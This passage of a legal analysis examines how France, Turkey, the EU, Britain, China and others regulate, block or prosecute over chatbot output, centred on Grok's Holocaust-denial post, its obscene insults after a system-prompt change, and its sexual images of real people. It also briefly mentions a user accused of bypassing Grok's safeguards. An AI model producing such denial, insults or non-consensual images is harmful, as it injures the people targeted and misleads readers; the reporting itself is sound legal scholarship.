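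Liability is harder to judge when a user provokes the chatbot. Suppose a user on X asks Grok to describe the president of Turkey as rudely as possible. The user intends a public insult and uses Grok to produce it, so a Turkish prosecutor could plausibly treat the user as the offender even though Grok chose the wording. That reasoning fails if the user asks only for an opinion of the president's economic policy and Grok replies with an obscenity. Users who goad a chatbot to find out what it will say fall between these two cases. A journalist testing it for bias may foresee an insult without wanting to insult anyone, and could face a real risk of liability in a country that accepts the weaker form of intent.

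AI companies have their own reasons to blame users. Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) describes xAI's lawsuit against a user accused of bypassing Grok's safeguards to generate illegal images. The claim is civil, so it has no direct bearing on criminal guilt, but a user who had bypassed the safeguards would be a more obvious defendant than the engineers who built them.

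### Grok and the gas chambers

French prosecutors are testing these questions in an investigation that did not initially involve a chatbot. On 12 January 2025, the Paris prosecutor's office received two reports, one from a member of parliament and one from a senior official, about the alleged use of X's algorithm for foreign interference (Parquet de Paris, 2025). The office handed the investigation to the national gendarmerie that July.

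On 17 November 2025, Grok replied in French to a user on X that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were "designed for disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus", as translated in *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*. According to LDH and SOS Racisme, it added that the traces of cyanide there were too small for repeated killings. Holocaust deniers have used that argument for decades. Scottish Legal News' *Elon Musk's AI chatbot investigated for Holocaust denial* reports that the reply appeared to confirm claims by a French neo-Nazi previously convicted of denial. The post stayed up for three days and drew more than a million views. DW reports that Grok later wrote that it had been wrong and that there was evidence the gas chambers had killed more than a million people.

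Prosecutors added the post to their investigation on 19 November. The next day the two groups announced a criminal complaint and a report to the media regulator. They said the post was predictable because X's algorithms favour hateful content and X does little to moderate it. That criticism of the company is reasonable, but a predictable error suggests negligence, and Article 24 bis requires intent.

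The investigation grew again after Grok produced sexual images of real people. On 3 February 2026 investigators searched X's French offices, and prosecutors summoned Elon Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews on 20 April. Parquet de Paris (2026) describes them as the platform's managers "in fact and in law" at the relevant time and says the aim is to make X comply with French law. Musk did not appear. Euronews' *Will Elon Musk appear before the French courts* (2026) reports that he had earlier called the investigation politically motivated and that American justice authorities have refused to cooperate with it.

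On 6 May the prosecutors opened a judicial investigation, which puts independent investigating judges in charge. Parquet de Paris (2026) lists nine groups of suspected offences, most of them about sexual images, personal data and X's computer systems. The last is disputing a crime against humanity, "facilitated by the artificial intelligence Grok". The prosecutors asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies (X.AI Holdings Corp, X Corp and xAI) under formal investigation. Formal investigation makes someone an official suspect and requires serious or consistent evidence, but it is not a conviction or a decision to hold a trial. If the suspects do not appear, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026).

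The judges do not appear to have announced a decision by early December 2026. In late August, Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutors' cybercrime section, was still calling in a forthcoming book for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, according to *Elon Musk* (Noude, 2026).

The word "facilitated" suggests that the prosecutors regard Grok as a tool and somebody else as the offender, but they don't identify that person in their statement or specify which suspects are linked to which offences. Yaccarino left X in July 2025, four months before the post about the gas chambers, so it is hard to see how she could be responsible for it. The request to investigate her may be based only on the other suspected offences.

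### A manager, an editor or the company

Someone at X or xAI may have learned of the post while it was still online. That knowledge would greatly strengthen the case for intent, because a manager who reads a denial of the gas chambers and decides to leave it up has chosen to keep those particular words online. Prosecutors would need evidence of who read the complaints and who could delete the post. They would also have to overcome the general rule in French law that failing to act is usually not enough to make someone an accomplice without some act of help or encouragement.

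French press law can hold a manager responsible for a text without proof that they read it. A newspaper or website must have a publication director, who answers for what it publishes. Under a 1982 law on audiovisual communication, which also covers the internet, if the message was fixed before it reached the public, the director counts as the main offender and the writer as an accomplice. If prosecutors cannot pursue the director, they pursue the writer or, failing that, the producer.

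Grok's software composed the whole post before anyone could see it, so the text was arguably fixed in advance. The defence could reply that this requirement exists so that the director can check the message, and that no person checks Grok's posts. That reply is not very convincing when the company runs the account. Directors already answer for articles they never read, because checking is their job, and a company that chooses to publish without checking should not be better off than a newspaper that checks carelessly.

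The defence has a better argument based on a 2011 decision of France's Constitutional Council. The Council held that the creator of an online forum cannot be criminally liable as its producer merely because of a user's message that they did not know about before it appeared. xAI could argue that its managers also did not know about Grok's reply beforehand. But the Council was considering messages from outsiders, and Grok's reply came from the company's own software. The court would have to decide, much as in Munich, whether the text is the company's own content, and one of its managers could get a criminal record.

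This route depends on the statement being public, so it fits Grok's account on X reasonably well but is a poor fit for a private conversation with ChatGPT. The prosecutors would still have to show who, if anyone, was Grok's publication director.

Companies can be convicted of most crimes in France, but Article 43-1 of the press law excludes offences covered by its rules on editors and authors, and the 1982 law has a similar exclusion. A government bill of July 2026 would lift both exclusions for Holocaust denial and certain hate offences. Sénat's *Projet de loi de cohésion républicaine* (2026) describes this change as introducing corporate criminal liability for these offences, which implies that it does not exist now. The denial allegation against the three companies therefore looks weak unless the prosecutors can show that the rules on editors and authors do not apply to a chatbot.

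Under the bill, a company could face a ban on receiving public subsidies and a fine of up to five times the maximum for a person, which currently makes the company's maximum 225,000 euros. The bill would not fully solve the problem of intent, because a French company is guilty only of offences that one of its governing bodies or representatives commits on its behalf. Prosecutors would still need to trace the denial to a decision somebody made.

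Another part of the bill avoids that difficulty. It would let designated police officers order the removal of manifestly illegal denial or incitement to hatred when it could seriously disturb public order. A hosting service that failed to comply within 24 hours would commit an offence, and a company could be fined up to 2 per cent of its worldwide turnover. A prosecutor would have to prove only that the service received the order and left the content up. X normally benefits from being a mere host, but under this offence it would have a reason to argue that Grok's post was X's own content, because it could then escape the penalty.

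The bill would also reword Article 24 bis to punish those who deny, minimise or outrageously trivialise the crimes. The Senate will debate it on 14 December 2026, according to Public Sénat's *Le projet de loi de lutte contre le racisme et l’antisémitisme* (2026). Even if parliament passes it, the new offences cannot apply to a post from November 2025, because France does not apply harsher criminal laws to earlier conduct.

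Germany and Turkey do not convict companies of crimes. German authorities can fine a company when a manager commits an offence or fails to supervise staff, but normally someone inside the company must have broken the law. To prosecute someone over an insulting answer from Grok, a Turkish prosecutor would have to find a guilty individual among xAI's staff in the United States or among Grok's users. A blocking order does not require a guilty individual. Turkey obtained such an order against some of Grok's posts in July 2025, while prosecutors were still investigating.

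## How do states block a chatbot, fine its operator or set its answers in advance?

Officials can block a chatbot if a network or platform can cut off access to it. Regulators can also fine a company for managing its service badly, regardless of who wrote the offending words. China also requires companies to test a chatbot's answers before the public can use it.

### From a request to a hidden post

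Turkey's internet law, Law No. 5651, sets out a typical blocking procedure. Article 8/A allows blocking on grounds that include national security and public order. A state body asks a criminal judgeship of peace, a single judge who deals with urgent measures, to block an item. If the judge agrees, the telecoms authority, BTK, sends the order to internet access providers and the platform, which have four hours to obey. In urgent cases BTK can block the item first, but it must go to a judge within 24 hours. The block lapses unless the judge confirms it within another 48 hours.

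Many Turkish blocks under other rules involve no judge. Nazli (2025), in *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account*, reports that Turkey blocked about 310,000 web addresses in 2024 and that courts ordered only 938 of those blocks. BTK was responsible for about 250,000, and the Turkish football federation for another 50,120.

How precise a block can be depends on who carries it out. An access provider can see that a customer has connected to X, but encryption hides which post the customer is reading, so the provider can block only all of X or none of it. X can delete a single post for everybody or hide it only from users who appear to be in Turkey. An order against a single post therefore depends on X's cooperation. If a large social network ignores such orders, Turkish authorities can ban advertising on it and ask a judge to slow its traffic by up to 90 per cent.

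If someone in Ankara asks ChatGPT about the president, the reply travels over an encrypted connection to that one person. Unless the user publishes it, it has no public address for BTK to list in an order. Deleting the reply from the user's history would not stop the model from composing a similar one. A court could order the operator to prevent a kind of statement, as the Munich court did with Google, but the result would depend on the operator's filters. Otherwise, the state can block the whole service, including its harmless answers. Article 8/A permits this when blocking the particular content is technically impossible or would not end the violation, and a prosecutor could argue that private chatbot answers meet both conditions.

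### Did Turkey ban Grok?

On 6 July 2025 xAI announced a change to Grok's system prompt that allowed it to make politically incorrect claims. According to the Turkish news site bianet, the new instructions also reportedly told Grok to treat the mainstream media as potentially biased. Users then asked Grok about political and religious figures, and it replied with obscenities about Erdoğan, Atatürk and the Prophet Muhammad. A pro-government television channel reported that the obscenities also targeted Erdoğan's late mother.

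Ankara's chief prosecutor opened an investigation without waiting for a complaint and applied to Ankara's 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace, which issued an order on 9 July. Associated Press' *Turkish court orders ban on Elon Musk’s AI chatbot Grok* describes the order as a ban on access to the chatbot from Turkey. But Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* describes it as a block on some of Grok's content, and cites the internet law expert Yaman Akdeniz, who put the number of posts at about 50.

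The confusion may have begun with the prosecutor's statement. In bianet's translation, the office "applied to the penal court for an access ban", and the court approved. The statement does not specify whether the ban covered the whole chatbot or a list of posts, and Turkish officials use "access ban" for both. A later bianet article, *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns*, describes an order against Grok as a whole, which nobody carried out, and a separate ruling of 9 July that blocked 50 posts.

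The order against the 50 posts is well documented. The wider order is doubtful, because its text does not seem to have been made public and the transport minister, Abdulkadir Uraloğlu, said that Turkey had not yet imposed a total ban but would do so if necessary. The court most likely ordered only the blocking of posts. If a wider order existed, it had little effect, since Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* found Grok still accessible inside Turkey. Grok's reply to Global Voices that it was "not banned outright" fits the other evidence, but a chatbot is not a reliable source on its own legal position.

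X carried out the narrower order by deleting some of the posts and hiding the others from users in Turkey, according to bianet. xAI also changed the chatbot, though probably not because of the Turkish court. Grok's praise of Hitler had drawn criticism in many countries, and xAI withdrew the new instruction for users generally. In a public statement that did not mention Turkey, the company promised to remove inappropriate posts and to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". The Turkish order alone would not have stopped the chatbot from producing the same insults in new posts.

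### Later Turkish orders

A Turkish court blocked four Grok posts in February 2025, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the monitoring group Expression Interrupted. Reuters and Global Voices both treated a later block, in July 2025, as the first time Turkey had blocked an AI tool's output. The 12 posts in the Stockholm Center for Freedom title come from four cases and do not include the 50 from July.

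| Order | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 4 posts about a civil service job for a deputy minister's relative | Blocked |
| July 2025 | About 50 posts containing alleged insults | X deleted some and hid the rest in Turkey |
| September 2025 | The whole @grok account | Still not enforced in August 2026 |
| December 2025 | 3 posts about alleged stock market manipulation involving a deputy minister | Blocked |
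| March 2026 | 3 posts about an academic appointment | Blocked |
| August 2026 | 2 posts about alleged fake diplomas | Blocked |

The four smaller cases concerned allegations about officials, politicians and public institutions, not obscene insults. The December order also covered 177 news reports, so the court treated Grok's answers much like more copies of a story it wanted to suppress. The Turkish lawyer Faruk Çayır warns that the next step could be to stop AI systems from answering questions on particular subjects, which he considers preventive censorship. That would also be the only way to make such orders work, because Grok can write a new post about the same allegation whenever someone asks.

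The order against the @grok account came in September 2025, again under Article 8/A. It went to internet service providers, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks access to Grok’s X account, citing national security*, but it was not clear which court had issued it. If X had complied, people in Turkey could no longer have got answers by mentioning Grok in a public post, but they could still have used the separate chat window inside X, as bianet points out.

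X does obey other Turkish orders against accounts. In August 2026 it hid the presidential campaign office account of Istanbul's jailed mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, from users in Turkey. Reuters' *X says Turkish court ordered block of Istanbul Mayor Imamoglu’s candidacy account* (2026) reports that X said the law required this, although it was challenging the order in court. Turkey blocked nearly 5,000 accounts on X in three months of 2026, according to bianet's *Turkey blocked access to nearly 5,000 X accounts in three months* (2026). X does not appear to have explained why its own chatbot's account remains visible.

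### Indonesia and Malaysia

Indonesia announced a block on Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia followed a day later. Both acted because Grok had made sexual images from photographs of real people, including children. Malaysia's communications regulator had already sent two notices to X and xAI, and considered their replies inadequate because the companies relied mainly on users to report abuse.

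Both governments objected to what the tool could do, so deleting the existing pictures would not have satisfied them. Their blocks also cut off people using the chatbot for harmless purposes, such as help with algebra. Users could get round the blocks with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country. The blocks were more useful as a means of bargaining. In mid-January X announced restrictions on editing pictures of real people. It also said it would stop users from generating images of real people in underwear and similar clothing in countries where this is illegal. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, and Indonesia did so conditionally on 1 February. European regulators were pressing X at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to the blocks.

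Both countries also have laws against insulting the head of state, but neither used them against Grok, so these cases are weak evidence of how they would respond to a chatbot whose text insulted a president or king.

### Fines in the European Union

The Digital Services Act lets the European Commission fine a very large online service without deciding whether each disputed post is unlawful. The Act's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. These services must assess their systemic risks, meaning harms that arise from how a service works or how people use it. Article 34 requires an assessment every year and before a service introduces a function likely to have a critical impact on these risks. Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks.

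The listed risks include the spread of illegal content, and a member state's own law can make content illegal, so Holocaust denial on X counts as illegal content in France and Germany. Harm to freedom of expression is also a listed risk. A company that suppressed every unkind remark about politicians might reduce the spread of illegal content but increase the harm to free expression.

Poland tried to use these rules in July 2025, the same week as the Turkish order, after Grok posted abuse about Polish politicians on X, including the prime minister, Donald Tusk. The digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said Poland would report Grok to the European Commission and wanted the Commission to investigate. Poland could have prosecuted someone under its own laws, but like France, it would have struggled to find a person who intended the words. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission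 can instead examine whether X took reasonable precautions before giving the chatbot a public account.

The Commission opened formal proceedings over Grok six months later, on 26 January 2026, after the scandal about sexual images. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions, and whether X sent it a special risk report before deploying them. The announcement does not refer to Poland's complaint, but it mentions sexual images only as an example of illegal content, so the Commission could also consider insults or Holocaust denial.

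X's own risk reports may be the Commission's best evidence. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of the platform's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a possible risk. She argues that X should have assessed Grok even if X calls it a separate service, because each of its three variants is either part of X or a related system. Her argument is strongest for the version that posts from an X account, since X's users encounter it without leaving the platform.

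The Commission can fine companies for missing or careless assessments. It fined the shopping site Temu 200 million euros after finding that Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of examining its own service. In *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, written for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, Sarah K (2026) calls such assessments a central tool of enforcement. If the Commission treats X the same way, it will not need to prove that a particular false or abusive answer harmed anybody.

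On 3 December 2026 Vergnolle still described the outcome as open. The Commission can fine X up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, but first it normally has to publish preliminary findings, let the company read the file and reply in writing, and consult a board of national regulators. This can take years. The Commission opened a case against Meta in April 2024 and published its preliminary findings on scam advertisements only in December 2026 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

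In December 2025 the Commission fined X 120 million euros over matters such as the blue checkmarks on X accounts, which regulators considered deceptive. The fine did not concern Grok. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the EU accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026. X is still asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support X's case, according to Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026). The US government may therefore also support an American company that the EU fines over a chatbot's speech.

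The same duties will soon cover a chatbot that mostly talks to people in private. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and OpenAI must comply by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. OpenAI will have to assess how ChatGPT might spread illegal content, even where no regulator can see the individual answers. In this respect risk duties suit chatbots better than blocking orders, which need an address to block. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the designation to be answered only as the Commission begins to supervise the service.

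Designation as a search engine would only determine which precautions OpenAI must take, so it would not by itself give the company a safe harbour in a defamation case.

### Britain's partial coverage

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 also regulates systems, but it was not written with chatbots in mind. It covers search engines and services on which users share content with one another, such as social networks. These services must reduce the risk of illegal content and remove it when it appears. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company and can seek court orders requiring others to withdraw their services from it or block access to it (Woodhouse, 2026, *The Online Safety Act*).

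The Act covers a chatbot that searches the internet or lets users share its answers, but not one that only writes its own replies. The government acknowledges that two chatbots with similar risks can therefore face different rules (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026). For example, Ofcom opened an investigation into X in 2026 over the sexual images, but could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way.

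The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers the power to close this gap. On 8 December the government opened a consultation on which services to include and what to require of them. It ends on 26 January 2027, and ministers plan to put regulations before Parliament later that year. Ofcom could then fine any provider in scope up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

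Even with the gap closed, the Act will do little for someone whom a chatbot falsely calls a convicted briber, because illegal content under the Act means content connected with a criminal offence, and defamation in England is a civil wrong. The Act will cover some hateful answers, since companies must actively guard against racially or religiously aggravated public order offences, among others. Holocaust denial is not in itself an offence in Britain, so the Act would apply only if the particular statement broke another law, for example by stirring up racial hatred.

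### Testing before release in China

Article 9 of China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services gives a chatbot's provider the responsibility of a producer of online content. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued the measures in July 2023, and they took effect that August. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not models that a company uses only internally. A Chinese regulator can start from Article 9, whereas the Munich court first had to decide whether an AI overview was Google's own statement.

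The provider may be a company that runs its own chatbot or supplies a model to other businesses through a software interface. Under Article 4 it must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image, promotes ethnic hatred or is false and harmful. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the problem by retraining the model or by other means, and report it to the authorities. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the regulator can have it blocked.

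A service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people also needs a security assessment and has to register its algorithm. In practice, a company needs the regulators' approval before it launches a chatbot for the general public. The Interim Measures do not specify what a model must do to pass. Technical guidance of February 2024 supplied the detail, and a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has been in effect since 1 November 2025. The "T" marks the standard as recommended, but a company that wants to register its chatbot has little choice but to follow it, because regulators use its tests to judge the application.

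The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: threats to core socialist values, discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights (such as their reputation and privacy), and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The company writes banks of test questions and checks the model's replies to a random sample from each.

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Required result |
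|---|---|---|---|
| Is the answer safe? | 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90 per cent acceptable |
| Does the model refuse when it should? | 500 questions on socialist values and discrimination | 300 | At least 95 per cent refused |
| Does the model answer when it should? | 500 questions on ordinary and politically sensitive subjects | 300 | No more than 5 per cent refused |

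A model can pass the first test even if 100 of its 1,000 answers are unacceptable, and the second even if it answers 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse. Regulators evidently accept that no model will follow the rules every time. But passing doesn't excuse the company if such an answer later reaches a user, because Article 9 still applies.

The third test rules out the easiest way to comply, which is to refuse everything that sounds political. The questions a model should answer must include some about China's political system, history and ethnic groups. The company therefore has to train the model to answer them acceptably, which may help explain the evasive or one-sided answers that researchers have measured in Chinese models. Defamation gets less attention. The general test covers damage to reputation, but the refusal bank doesn't have to include questions about named private people,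 so a model could pass even if it occasionally accused one of them of a made-up crime.

Testing also affects answers in private conversations, which a Turkish blocking order does not, because users across China receive answers from a model that the company has already adjusted to pass. However, the company can prepare for the test because it writes the question banks itself, within the limits of the standard. Users will also phrase their questions in ways that the company did not foresee.

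### The American government as a customer

In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under the first, truth-seeking, a model should prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. Under the second, ideological neutrality, developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

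Like the Chinese standard, the order sets out in advance what a model should say about contested matters. It is also less neutral than the title of its second principle suggests, because it singles out "diversity, equity and inclusion" as a dogma that models must not favour. A company that wants the contract may reasonably conclude that a left-wing bias is riskier than a right-wing one.

The American conditions have a much smaller legal effect than China's assessment, which a developer must pass before it can lawfully offer a chatbot to the public there. A developer that rejects the American conditions loses federal customers but can keep selling the same model to everyone else. If a company breaks the conditions after signing, the agency can end the contract and charge the company the cost of removing the model. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to put the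 principles into contracts. It asked for documents about the model and a way for users to report bad answers, but it set no national question bank or pass mark.

The First Amendment helps explain why the government chose this route. A law requiring every chatbot to be ideologically neutral would regulate private speech by its viewpoint, and would probably fail in court. The government has more freedom to specify what the software it buys should do, but that freedom has limits. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not make organisations that accepted federal money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the condition reached beyond the programme that the money paid for. An AI company could make a similar argument if an agency used a contract to try to control its public chatbot. The order applies only to the models that agencies buy, so a company can give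 federal staff a version with a separate system prompt and leave the public one unchanged.

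## Which court can judge an answer, and how far does its order reach?

A company sued abroad over its chatbot's answer can raise four separate objections: the court has no power to hear the case, another country's law applies, the court's order cannot cover users elsewhere, and courts in the company's home country will not enforce the order. A company that loses on the first three may still never pay, because the courts where it keeps its money may refuse to enforce the judgment.

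### The country where someone reads it

Courts developed most of the rules in cases about newspapers and websites. In October 2000 the American magazine *Barron's* put an article online that the Australian businessman Joseph Gutnick said portrayed him as a money-launderer. Its publisher, Dow Jones, edited the magazine in New York and kept its web servers in New Jersey. Gutnick sued in the state of Victoria, where he lived, and promised not to sue anywhere else. Dow Jones said the magazine had 14 subscribers in Australia, five of them in Victoria, although nearly 1,700 Australians subscribed to the website that carried the article, according to PBS (2002).

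In *Dow Jones & Company Inc v Gutnick* (2002), the High Court of Australia held that online defamation occurs where a reader downloads the text, as long as the claimant has a reputation there. The Victorian court could therefore hear Gutnick's case and would apply Victorian law. The judges reasoned mainly that an article does not harm a reputation until somebody reads and understands it. Dow Jones had argued that it published the article in New Jersey, so that state's law should apply, and that otherwise a publisher would have to consider the law of every country on earth. The judges rejected this argument, noting that a publisher might put its servers in a country because costs are low there, or use servers in several countries, and that a reader cannot tell which server supplied the page.

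The judges said it was unrealistic to fear that publishers would have to check every article against defamation laws "from Afghanistan to Zimbabwe". They reasoned that a publisher who knows whom an article is about can almost always tell which defamation law that person could use. This is much less true of a chatbot than of a magazine, because a magazine's editors know the subject before they publish, while nobody at the chatbot company knows who the next question will be about.

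The rest of the reasoning fits chatbots fairly well. A private answer first appears on the user's screen, so the user's location is the natural place of publication. The judges also thought that people who put material on the web know that anyone can read it. A chatbot operator has less excuse than Dow Jones had in 2002, because it can withhold its service from a country whose law it considers too risky.

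### A person's centre of interests

In the European Union, the Brussels I Regulation determines which courts can hear a civil claim against a defendant based in a member state. A claimant can sue in the defendant's home country or where the harm occurred. In 1995, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) decided that a person defamed by a newspaper could sue in the publisher's home country for all the harm, or in any country where the paper circulated for only the harm done there.

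In *eDate Advertising and MGN* (2011), the CJEU added another option for claims against websites. In one of the two joined cases, a man convicted of murdering an actor sued the operator of an Austrian website in Germany to stop it from using his full name in reports about the crime. In the other, the French actor Olivier Martinez and his father sued a British publisher in Paris over an article about the actor and Kylie Minogue. Because people can read online content anywhere and it may be impossible to measure the harm in any single country, the court allowed a person to claim for all of the harm in the country where they have their centre of interests. This is usually where they live, though their work can tie them more closely to another country.

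A company can also sue where it has its centre of interests. In the CJEU's *Bolagsupplysningen and Ilsjan* (2017), an Estonian company that did most of its business in Sweden sued a Swedish trade association that had put it on an online blacklist for fraud. The court held that a company's centre of interests is where it carries out most of its economic activity, even if its registered office is elsewhere. It also held that a request to correct or remove online content is "single and indivisible", so only a court with jurisdiction over all the harm can grant it. A claimant therefore cannot get a removal order from the courts of every country where someone read the page.

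LG München I, the regional court that ruled against Google in May 2026, applied this rule in paragraph 21 of its judgment. It noted that the publishers had their registered offices in Munich and that people there could read the AI Overviews. The Estonian case requires a fuller analysis, because a registered office is not decisive, but nothing suggested that the publishers did most of their business outside Germany. The rule covers only defendants based in the EU, which suggests that the publishers sued Google's Irish company, not its Californian parent.

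An offended person can use the rule only if the content is about them. In April 2017, the website of a regional newspaper in Regensburg referred for a few hours to the "Polish extermination camp of Treblinka", which was a Nazi camp in occupied Poland. A survivor of Auschwitz sued in Warsaw for the injury to his national identity and dignity. In *Mittelbayerischer Verlag KG v SM* (2021), the CJEU held that he could not rely on his centre of interests, because the newspaper could not have foreseen a lawsuit from someone it had not mentioned. The content must contain "objective and verifiable elements" that identify the claimant as an individual (judgment quoted in Lutzi 2021, *Case C-800/19*). Neither a Turkish citizen in Munich suing over a chatbot's insult to the president of Turkey nor a Holocaust survivor suing over a general denial of the genocide could therefore use this rule.

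The CJEU assumed that a publisher knows whom its content concerns when putting it online. An AI company could argue that it does not know this and could not foresee a lawsuit in Munich. This argument is weak if the answer names the claimant, because the test depends on the content itself. The company also chose to offer a service that answers questions about named people.

### Whose law applies?

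A court that can hear a case doesn't necessarily apply its own country's law. The EU's Rome II Regulation determines which law courts in nearly all member states apply to most torts, so a court in Vienna should apply the same law as one in Munich. But Article 1(2)(g) excludes violations of privacy and personality rights, including defamation. Each country uses its own rules to choose the law for such claims, so the result can depend on where the claimant sues.

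The Munich court first considered several EU laws. The publishers were companies, so the GDPR did not protect them. The EU's AI Act would at most have let them complain to a regulator, and it leaves other legal remedies intact. Rome II did not cover the claim. The court therefore turned to Article 40 of the introductory act to Germany's civil code, which lets an injured person demand the law of the country where the harm occurs. The publishers had asked for German law, and the court found that the overviews were aimed mainly at German-speaking users.

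Google may have had an argument that the court did not discuss. EU law gives online services some protection from the stricter laws of other member states. Under the CJEU's *eDate* ruling, a German court hearing a defamation case may apply German law to a service based in Ireland, but apart from narrow exceptions it may not impose stricter requirements than Irish law would. Google could raise this on appeal, though it might gain little, since Irish law has also traditionally required a publisher to prove that a damaging statement is true. The protection does not help a company that serves European users directly from the United States.

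### When is a private answer directed at a country?

The American company xAI could not rely on the Brussels rules when it defended Grok's post about state funding before a Hamburg court. Those rules let each member state decide when its courts will hear cases against defendants from outside the EU. German courts require the content to have an objective connection with Germany, meaning that the claimant's interest in their reputation and the publisher's interest in free expression may actually conflict there. It is not enough that people in Germany can open the page.

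LG Hamburg found that connection because Grok had written in German, under a German user's post, for readers in Germany, about a German association. The order mistakenly calls xAI the German association, but it clearly means the claimant. *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, identifies the claimant as the campaign group Campact and notes that the court did not rely on Grok's general availability in Germany.

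This test is harder to apply to a private answer. A newspaper chooses its language and its readers, but a chatbot replies in whatever language the user writes. Suppose a German tourist in Tokyo asks ChatGPT, in German, about a company in Osaka. The reply's only reader is German, but any harm would be in Japan. A court can infer something about the user from the language of the reply, but almost nothing about OpenAI's intentions.

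A court could instead consider whether the service as a whole is directed at its country. A company that offers its chatbot in Austria, takes payment in euros and advertises to Austrians has directed the service at Austria, and arguably every answer it gives there. This test would be simple to apply, but on its own it is too broad, because it would give an Austrian court power over a false answer given there about a shopkeeper in Peru, whose neighbours and customers will never hear of it.

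A more sensible test is where the reader was and whether the claimant had a reputation there. The answer's language can be evidence of who was likely to understand it. Under this test, the company's decision to operate in a country makes a lawsuit there foreseeable, while the requirement of a local reputation excludes the shopkeeper in Peru.

The centre-of-interests rule also fits private answers imperfectly. The CJEU adopted it because anyone in the world can read a website and nobody can measure the harm country by country. A private answer may have only one reader, and the operator's records may show which country that reader was in. A company could therefore argue for the older newspaper rule, under which a court in the reader's country can award damages only for harm suffered there. There are still good reasons to let a person sue at home, because the chatbot may give the same false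 answer to the next person who asks, in any country, and the claimant usually has no access to the records.

### Orders that apply abroad

A court with power over a company must still decide which users its order covers. The Austrian politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek asked Facebook to delete a user's insulting comment about her. Facebook refused, and courts in Vienna found that the comment was excessively harmful and suggested, without any evidence, that she had done something unlawful (SVW, *Countries can order Facebook to take down content and restrict worldwide access*). Facebook then disabled access to the comment in Austria (Stones Law, *National courts can order worldwide takedown says CJEU in case against Facebook*), but people elsewhere could still read it.

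The Austrian courts asked whether EU law allowed them to issue an order with worldwide effect. According to the press release on the CJEU's *Judgment in Case C-18/18 Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019), EU law does not prevent such an order, as long as the national court respects international law. The judgment did not require a worldwide order or explain what international law permits.

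Nine days earlier, the same court had decided *Google v. CNIL*. The French data protection authority, CNIL, had fined Google 100,000 euros because Google removed certain links about individuals only from European versions of its search engine. The court held that EU law requires removal across the EU but not worldwide. EU law also requires measures that prevent or seriously discourage people in the EU from reaching the links through other versions of the site. The two judgments are compatible, although Bank of Cyprus' *Contradicting rulings or an astute strategy to expand territorial scope* raises the possibility that they conflict. The court also said in *CNIL* that a national authority may order worldwide removal after weighing privacy against freedom of information.

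| Dispute | What the company had done | Decision on reach |
|---|---|---|
| *Google v. Equustek*, Canada, 2017 | Removed web pages from google.ca | Google must remove them worldwide |
| *Google v. CNIL*, EU, 2019 | Removed links from European versions of its search engine | EU law requires removal across the EU, but countries may order more |
| *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook*, EU, 2019 | Hid the comment in Austria | EU law allows a worldwide order |
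| *eSafety Commissioner v. X*, Australia, 2024 | Hid a video in Australia | No worldwide removal |
| Munich publishers v. Google, Germany, 2026 | Showed a different overview | No limit to Germany |

The Canadian Supreme Court went furthest in *Equustek*, ordering Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. The company, Datalink, had sold a competitor's technology as its own and kept doing so online in defiance of court orders. The order applied worldwide because most of Datalink's sales were outside Canada. The court added that Google could ask the Canadian courts to change the order if obeying it would break another country's law.

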